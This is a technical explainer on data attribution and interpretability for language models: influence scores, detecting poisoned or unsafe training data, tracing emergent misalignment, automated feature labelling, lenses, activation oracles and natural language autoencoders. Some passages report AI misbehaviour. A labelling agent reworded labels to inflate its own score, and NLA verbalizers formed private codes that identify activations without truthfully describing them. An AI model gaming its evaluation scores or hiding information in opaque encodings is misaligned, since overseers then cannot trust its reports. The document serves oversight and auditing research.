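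Agreement between families was low, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only for word overlap and embeddings.

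Developers who use a fast method such as BM25 to choose which documents the slower EK-FAC will score may discard some that EK-FAC would have ranked highly. Schoenegger and Roth therefore recommend a filter from the same family as EK-FAC, such as gradient similarity. They didn't retrain any models to check which rankings were right. Two methods that disagree can still do equally well in a removal test, because different sets of documents may support the same output.

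### Finding unsafe, poisoned or mislabelled examples

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested attribution methods on three practical tasks and found that none was best at all of them. These are some of their results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models:

| Task and measure | BM25 | Activation similarity | Gradient similarity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unsafe examples (precision-recall score) | Not tested | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.627 |
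| The same, with safe lookalikes added | Not tested | 0.585 | 0.442 | 0.372 |
| Finding the source of a fact (share found in the top 50) | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.491 |
| Selecting fine-tuning data (accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test) | 59.5 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 |

LESS is a gradient method that adjusts for the optimizer. In Jiao and colleagues' fact-tracing test, BM25 did worse than the gradient methods, but in Chang and colleagues' test it did better. Jiao and colleagues had changed names in the training text, such as Microsoft to Google, so that methods could rely less on shared wording.

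For the first task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used similar unsafe examples as queries. Activation similarity found nearly all of them. Its score fell sharply when the data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but train the opposite behaviour. The score of WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful text, barely changed, from 0.827 without the refusals to 0.817 with them. A developer looking for openly harmful text should therefore try a classifier first.

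Classifiers are less useful for poisoned examples that look harmless. Bergson includes a notebook that uses gradients to detect poisoned data in about five minutes on a small GPU. However, the strongest results in this area come from examples that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than a real attacker's.

To find mislabelled data, a developer can use self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. An example with a wrong label often has high self-influence because its label conflicts with the rest of the data. Koh and Liang tested this by flipping the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset. They found the errors faster by checking emails in order of self-influence than by checking them at random or by highest loss.

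### Selecting training data

Attribution has a weaker record in choosing training data. When Jiao and colleagues selected fine-tuning examples for three benchmarks, LESS did slightly worse on each than the average of three random selections, while using about 11 times as much compute. A weighted form of activation similarity did better, scoring 62.4% on MMLU compared with 60.2% for random selection.

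The differences in pretraining were small. After the longer of two training runs, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.83% with random data, 50.26% with data chosen by gradient similarity and 50.63% with data chosen by a classifier for educational text. The classifier added 7% to the compute, while gradient similarity multiplied it by 11.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves pretraining decisions. An influence ranking applies only to the training run it came from, but if developers can identify a property that the influential documents share, they can test that property on new data and reuse it without recalculating scores.

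Matlin and colleagues also warn against simply adding more of the data that was most influential in the past. A document that helped a model learn a skill may be redundant once the model has it, and one that had no effect early on may become useful later. They propose comparing attribution-based selection rules with rules that need less compute, testing both on new data and giving each the same total compute, including the compute spent on finding the rule. Their position fails if the attribution-based rules don't perform better in this comparison.

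They report no new experiments, and Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that the test will be hard to pass. The test also covers only one use of attribution. A developer who wants to explain a particular fault doesn't need a rule that works on future datasets, but they still have to show that removing the suspected examples reduces the fault.

### Explaining unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it give harmful answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used Bergson to find which examples contributed most. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions ten times each. Another model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned.

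They then removed 20% of the training examples in different ways and retrained, using 12 combinations of starting values and data order each time:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

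All the examples were harmful, but they didn't contribute equally. Influence scores captured differences that the harmfulness classifier mostly missed. Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, despite its low LDS on the Bergson leaderboard.

Even so, removing a fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place. Low-influence examples also caused misalignment. When a model was trained on only 5% of the data, up to 60% of its answers were misaligned if the examples were chosen to cause the most misalignment, and about 20% if they were chosen to cause the least. The scores worked best on the model that produced them, so a ranking from one model family is only a rough guide to another. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes similar retraining tests for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, and also reports that examples in the same category could differ in their effects.

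Whole documents can be too large a unit for this kind of filtering. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic outputs from a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents had high scores because of common words or a few unusual tokens. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

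Quirke and colleagues also worked with tokens when they traced a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

### A low-cost check

Developers can run a removal test on their own data by training a small LoRA adapter instead of the whole model:

1. Choose a measure of the fault, such as the percentage of faulty answers to 50 prompts. Use half of the prompts to calculate influence and keep the other half for testing.
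2. Prepare four training sets: the full data, and three copies that each leave out the same amount of text. Remove the top examples by influence from one, the top examples by BM25 from another, and random examples from the third.
3. Train an adapter on each set with the same five seeds, and draw new random examples for each seed. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses this design for GPT-2.
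4. Compare the fault rates, and run a general quality test to see whether the removal damaged anything else.

This takes 20 short training runs, or a little over three hours if each one takes ten minutes. Removing equal amounts of text, rather than equal numbers of examples, keeps a method from gaining an advantage by favouring long documents.

Suppose the fault rate is 30% with the full data, 29% after random removal, 24% after BM25 removal and 15% after influence removal, and results vary by about two points between seeds. The influence ranking has clearly found examples that matter, and the developer can read them to decide whether to correct or delete them. Other results call for different actions:

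| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Influence and BM25 reduce the fault equally | The examples share distinctive wording with the fault | Use BM25, which needs much less compute |
| Random removal helps just as much | The fault depends on how much the model trains | Try fewer training steps |
| No removal helps | The ranking is wrong, many other examples teach the same thing, or the fault was there before | Test the model without the adapter, then remove more examples |

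If removing the highest-scoring examples seems to have no effect, the developer can also try removing the lowest-scoring ones. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, this changed the misalignment rate about twice as much as removing the highest-scoring examples. If the fault became clearly more frequent, that would show that the scores contain useful information, even if removing the top examples doesn't fix it.

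An adapter may learn differently from a fully fine-tuned model. If the deployed model was fully fine-tuned, the developer should repeat the most successful removal with the real training procedure before permanently changing the dataset.

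## Labelling features and neurons in words

An SAE's features come with numbers instead of names. A developer who finds feature 4,217 active on a faulty output still has to work out what it stands for, and nobody has time to read example texts for every feature in an SAE with 100,000 of them. Automated labelling gives that reading to a language model:

1. Run a large sample of text through the model under study and record where each feature fires (has a value above zero) and how strongly.
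2. Show another language model, the explainer, some passages in which a feature fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. The answer is the label.
3. Give a judge, which can be the same language model, the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the feature fires. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

The same steps work for a single neuron in an MLP, which is where the method began.

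### From neurons to features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI's announcement reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, with just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scoring at least 0.8 out of 1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels GPT-4 was most confident in. Even these had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

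Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so no short label could fit them. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, and most labelling work moved to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons.

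### Simulation and detection scores

Bills and colleagues used simulation scoring, in which the judge predicts how strongly the neuron or feature fires at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Suppose a feature's real values on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. A judge that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.97, but it would score 0 if it put the 10 one token later.

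Detection scoring asks only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, so both of those predictions would count as correct. Suppose the judge sees 20 passages in which the feature fires and 20 in which it doesn't. Using the label, it catches 16 of the first group and rejects 18 of the second:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (16/20 + 18/20) = 85%

Because most features fire rarely, a label can pick out most of the passages in which a feature fires and still be wrong about nearly all the passages it picks out. If a feature fires in 0.1% of passages, for example, it fires in 100 out of 100,000. A label that picks out 80% of those and 10% of the rest will pick out 80 passages in which the feature fires and 9,990 in which it doesn't. The feature therefore fires in only 80 of the 10,070 passages picked out, or about 0.8%.

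The label can still help a developer who starts from the feature, because 80% of the passages that make the feature fire fit the label. But a passage that fits the label will almost never make the feature fire, so the label can't be used to predict when it will. The label is probably much too broad, such as "legal text" for a feature that fires on one kind of clause. Twenty non-firing passages are too few to detect this reliably. A label that rejected all 20 could still fit as many as 14% of non-firing passages, at 95% confidence.

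Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a label, using 100 passages per feature. The last column gives the rank correlation with scores from people.

| Scoring method | What the judge does | Cost per 100,000 features, at 2024 prices | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's value at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature fires in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
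| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Nothing; a small model measures how similar the label and the passage are | $50 | 0.32 |

Writing the labels cost $20 per 100,000 features, and scoring them by detection cost about 30 times as much. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. A label that names a common word but leaves out its context can score well in fuzzing and badly in detection.

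The choice of passages matters as much as the method. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that a rare feature may never fire in a random sample of text. A judge that always answers "no" would then be right every time, whatever the label. Developers therefore need to deliberately include passages where the feature fires.

Yes-or-no scoring also ignores how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang instead give the judge three passages with low, medium and high activation and ask it to put them in order. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. They tested the method on 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a label that swapped the strong and medium triggers. It scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

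### Delphi, SAELens and Neuronpedia

EleutherAI's Delphi is an open-source library for writing and scoring labels. Its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, includes an example like this one, which uses a small model and a set of features already trained on it:

```
python -m delphi EleutherAI/pythia-160m \
  EleutherAI/Pythia-160m-SST-k32-32k \
  --hookpoints layers.5.mlp --max_latents 100 \
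  --n_tokens 10_000_000 --scorers detection \
  --filter_bos --name pythia-test
```

Delphi records activations for 10 million tokens, labels the first 100 features in layer 5 and scores the labels by detection. It also logs how many firing and non-firing passages the judge got wrong, which a developer needs for the calculation above. The default explainer, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, takes up about 35 GB for its weights alone. Developers without a large enough GPU can use a hosted model through OpenRouter if they can send their text to an outside service.

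The choice of text sample affects how many features can be labelled. When Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of the features in a large Gemma 2 9B SAE never fired, so there were no examples to base their labels on. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

The other is the choice of non-firing passages. Random passages make the test easy. For a feature that fires on drug doses, even a label as broad as "medical text" will separate the firing passages from recipes and sports reports. Setting `non_activating_source` to `"FAISS"` selects non-firing passages that resemble the firing ones. Delphi then also shows some of them to the explainer, which makes an overly broad label less likely.

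Developers who first need to load or train an SAE can use *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024). Its tutorials cover both tasks and the logit lens, which lists the output tokens that a feature's direction makes more likely.

Labels already exist for many open-weight models. Neuronpedia lets developers search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels, or by entering text to see which ones fire. Each feature's page shows the passages that activate it most strongly, the tokens it promotes and how often it fires, and lets developers test new text. Developers can also download the labels in bulk. The labels describe features in the original model, so a developer with a fine-tuned version should check that important features still fire on the same kind of text.

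### How labels go wrong

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described what triggers a feature although its main role was to affect the output. Three were hard to read, including an 89-word label that a person replaced with 14 words. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

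An explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write a specific label that doesn't cover the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were better for ruling out passages where the feature doesn't fire, but much worse for identifying weak activations. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's data, activations below the top group made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier. Sampling from the whole range helps, but sometimes produces labels too broad to mean much.

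A high score doesn't rule out this fault. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% in detection. After investigating by hand, a researcher wrote a label that also included "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Over 27 features, labels by human experts averaged 58.0% and Delphi's averaged 85.1%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' labels were more accurate but that the judge applied the qualifications in them poorly. They also built an agent that could test its own hypotheses, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It scored 80.9%, but it often reworded labels to raise the score. A developer should therefore use scores to discard bad labels, and test the few labels that matter by writing new passages.

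**Merged concepts.** A feature may fire on two unrelated things, such as mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. If the explainer's examples cover only one of them, the label will too. Zhang and Wang found that this problem is slightly worse for the most active features. In tests on more than 600 SAEs, the judge put passages in the right order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, and 64.1% of the time for the others. The gap is small, but the most active features appear in the most explanations.

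**Split concepts.** Several features may also share one concept. Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". They rarely fire together, so an explainer would give them different labels. But their output directions are similar, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the logit of the test word "aim" by about 0.6. A developer who turned off only one might wrongly conclude that their shared effect didn't matter.

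In a related fault, called absorption, a general feature does not fire on a specific case because another feature already covers that case. A feature labelled "cities" might fire on nearly every city but not on Paris, which has its own feature. Before treating a feature as the model's only one for a concept, developers can look for others with a similar output direction. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7.

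### Testing what a feature does to the output

A label based on what triggers a feature can be accurate without describing what the feature does. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate label in either case.

Some features have no simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. A label based on its triggers scored only 0.6 in detection, where guessing would score 0.5. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are mainly about the output.

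To find out what a feature does, a developer has to change it:

1. List the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. This takes one multiplication and suggests what to look for.
2. Steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream while it continues some neutral prompts. Do the same with a few random features for comparison.
3. Ablate the feature on prompts where it normally fires, by subtracting its contribution, and see what changes in the output.

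Steering a feature labelled "reputation" might change the model's output as the label predicts, even if the feature had no part in the fault under investigation. To find out what the feature contributed to a particular answer, developers can ablate it.

Parkhamchuk and Payne got the best results at steering strengths of about 2 to 3, and higher values produced gibberish. Very strong steering can also make any feature look meaningful, because a model that repeats one word is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how much the steering changes the model's next-token probabilities.

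They turn the steering test into a score by giving a judge the steered text and measuring how probable it finds the label:

intervention score = average of log P(label | steered text) − log P(label | normal text)

If the judge gives the label a probability of 2% after steered text and 0.1% after normal text, the score is ln(20), or about 3.0. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature that seems to have no good label may be better labelled by its effect.

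### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. They had also traced circuits through these neurons without training an SAE.

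Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest claim. A neuron in a recent model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts the positive and negative halves separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and criteria, so the difference between them is not a direct measure of progress.

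Cammarata proposes that neurons expand from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the mixture arbitrary. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. Critics are more skeptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a top model's workings are understood.

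A companion paper in November supplied firmer evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write labels for them. They tested the labels in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge using the label distinguished passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** They replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that the judge had predicted from the label. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
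- **Writing new text.** From the label alone, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most persuasive because it measures whether the label captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Random text makes the detection test easy. If the neuron fired in 0.1% of passages and the judge were right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fired, then the neuron would have fired in only about 2% of the passages the judge picked out.

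*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looks at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and the apostle John. Its existing automatic label, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This could explain part of the conflict with the 2023 results, which were based only on what made neurons fire.

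Explanations could still be long even if every neuron were readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even with a perfect label for each neuron, a developer would still need attribution to find the few that mattered for an answer. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure with a labelling study.

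If the claims about neurons hold up, developers could label neurons without training an SAE or worrying about what it had lost. But they would need separate labels for positive and negative activations, and each label would have to cover both the trigger and the effect. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so it would need 73,728 labels. These would cost about $15 at Paulo and colleagues' price, but between $29,000 and $125,000 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices for an agent. Labelling only the neurons that attribution picks out would be much more practical.

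Neurons also work well for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their triggers and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A middle option is to label groups of neurons that fire together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that such groups were better than SAE features for steering Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2.

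For now, a labelled SAE is probably the fastest way for a developer to get answers about a model that already has one. Neurons are a reasonable choice for a model without one.

### ELIA: explaining the charts

Even with good labels, an attribution graph is hard for non-specialists to read. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that draws interactive charts of results from input attribution, circuit tracing and function vectors, which are directions that represent a task the model has picked up from examples. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then explains each chart in words.

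In a user study, people clearly preferred interactive charts to simpler, static ones. Their comprehension scores did not correlate significantly with their previous experience with language models. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations closed the gap between experts and newcomers.

The lack of a significant correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. With 20 participants, for example, even a correlation of 0.4 would not be significant. Testing whether people understood the explanation also doesn't show whether it was faithful to the model. The vision-language model can misread a chart, and the chart may misrepresent the computation. A developer can use the text to decide where to look, but should check any specific claim, such as which token had the highest score, against the numbers behind the chart.

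## Describing a single activation in words

A feature label summarizes how a feature behaves across thousands of texts. To find out what a model represents at one token of one prompt, a developer can instead turn that token's activation directly into words. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens each return a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. An activation oracle answers a question about the activation, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a free-form description of it.

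| Tool | Output | Preparation for each model | Work for each activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Ranked vocabulary tokens | None | One matrix multiplication |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked vocabulary tokens | Gradients on 10 to 1,000 short prompts | Two matrix multiplications |
| Activation oracle | Answer to a question | Fine-tuning a copy of the model on questions and answers | Generating an answer |
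| NLA | A few short paragraphs | Fine-tuning two copies of the model, then reinforcement learning | Generating about 500 tokens |

The lenses can only list words, but they produce the list with a fixed calculation. Oracles and NLAs use a second language model to write the text, and that model can invent things the activation doesn't contain.

### The logit lens

A model computes its logits by normalizing the final value of the residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W. The logit lens applies this last step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

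logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The logit lens shows roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. This works well in late layers, where the residual stream is already close to its final value. Earlier layers may store a concept in a different direction from the one that makes the model say its name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer is "red", with "Mars" as an intermediate step. The logit lens shows both words in later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones.

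### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for these changes of direction. For each layer ℓ, a developer computes a matrix:

Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)

Each Jacobian is a table of gradients. It shows how much every number in the final residual stream at token t′ would change if a number in the activation at token t changed slightly. The average covers many prompts, every token t, and every token t′ from t onwards. Averaging over prompts removes effects that depend on one particular text. Including later tokens helps to find concepts that the model isn't about to name but could name further on. The lens multiplies the activation by this matrix before the usual last step:

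Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jℓ h))

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the final layer uses the first for " nine" and the second for " wall". If a middle layer stores " nine" as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens returns " wall". The Jacobian lens returns " nine" because it first multiplies the activation by Jℓ, which in this case is the matrix that swaps the numbers.

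In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The calculation never appeared in the output, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it returned the next piece of "crookedly".

The lens's directions also influence the model's output. When the model had to think of a sport, swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed its answer from soccer to rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most probable outputs 88% of the time.

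The word lists have several limits, however:

- Each entry is a single token. On a transcript about blackmail, the lens returned "black". An extension called the template lens returned "blackmail", but it needs a few hundred runs to prepare each word.
- A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.
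- A combination of up to 25 of the lens's directions accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in activations, so a concept missing from the list may still be in the activation.

Preparing the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, that means 768,000 passes for 1,000 prompts, or 7,680 for 10. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, 10 prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, a trained alternative that tends to show the final answer instead of the steps before it. Many developers can skip the preparation because Neuronpedia offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B.

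### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The developer inserts an activation into the oracle's prompt in place of a token's embedding and adds a question, such as which language the text is in. This is convenient for checking one property across many activations.

Fine-tuning an oracle requires activations for which the right answer is known. In one training example, the user asks the assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The oracle receives an activation from that conversation, and the right answer is that the assistant engages the user with paradoxes. Before this stage, an oracle can be trained on the simpler task of reproducing up to 50 tokens of the text that came before an activation.

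Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the test scores by 10% in either direction. For example, the researchers asked either why the assistant had given an answer or whether it had done so out of ethical concern.

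The oracles also invented answers confidently. In a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle claimed that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is as memorable as a brand name, which had nothing to do with the conversation. Both problems may be smaller in better-trained oracles, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a single, narrow set of questions. But more of the simpler practice doesn't always help. After two or three million sequences, the oracles ignored the question in one test and tried to reproduce the earlier text.

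A question can suggest its own answer, so a developer should try several wordings and ask the same question about activations from unrelated texts. If an oracle answers that the activation refers to fraud for 30% of ordinary invoices, the same answer for one suspicious invoice is weak evidence.

### How an NLA works

NLAs don't need a question. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and has used it to audit models before release, including cases of replies in the wrong language and misreported tool results. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

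- The **verbalizer** receives an activation and writes a description of it.
- The **reconstructor** receives only the description and predicts the original activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from.

Nobody has to supply correct descriptions of the activations. Training instead rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between each activation h, scaled to a length of 1, and its reconstruction ĥ:

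loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training has four steps:

1. **Collect activations.** Run the model on a large sample of text and record activations from one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the model.
2. **Supervised warm start.** An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists.
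3. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and a description earns a higher reward if its reconstruction has a smaller error. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.
4. **Updating the reconstructor.** Alongside step 3, the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

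A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its warm start, because the loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even though the reconstructions kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here, h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting that average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the activations' average squared distance is 0.50 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

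The warm start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by five tests in which the researchers knew something the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% in a classification test.

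### Why a false description can score well

The reconstruction loss rewards a description that identifies the activation, even if the description is false. A library's shelf number similarly identifies a book without describing what happens in it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* bases its criticism of NLAs on this difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully.

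Suppose the verbalizer writes "a nurse called Anna" whenever an activation represents Mary receiving the milk. If the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase back into the right activation, the false description gets a perfect score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports private codes of this kind in toy models trained on invented stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Replacing the original reconstructor with a separately trained one exposed them, as the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

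A false claim can also remain in a description because it has little effect on the reconstruction. Dingeto tested this on a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and running the reconstructor again. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test often misses information known to be in the activation. But the reconstructions stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and became much worse when the content words were masked, which suggests that they depend on the general topic and very little on specific facts.

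The verbalizer is a language model, so it can also add plausible details from its general knowledge. For example, given an activation about a shop and a bottle of milk, it could describe the text as a children's story even if nothing in the activation indicates that.

Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. Developers who train an NLA should therefore use tests that resemble its intended use to decide when to stop.

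### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break before the second line already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model has planned the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in four steps:

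1. Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Turn both the original and the edited description into activations with the reconstructor.
3. Subtract the first activation from the second to get a direction.
4. Add that direction to the model's residual stream at the line break and let the model finish the poem.

This worked about half the time. At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. Other completions were partly incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

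The result supports only the part of the description that changed. Both versions also contained invented phrases, such as "Wearing my white jacket", so the subtraction largely cancelled out their effects. The direction might also have made the model more likely to say "mouse" in any context.

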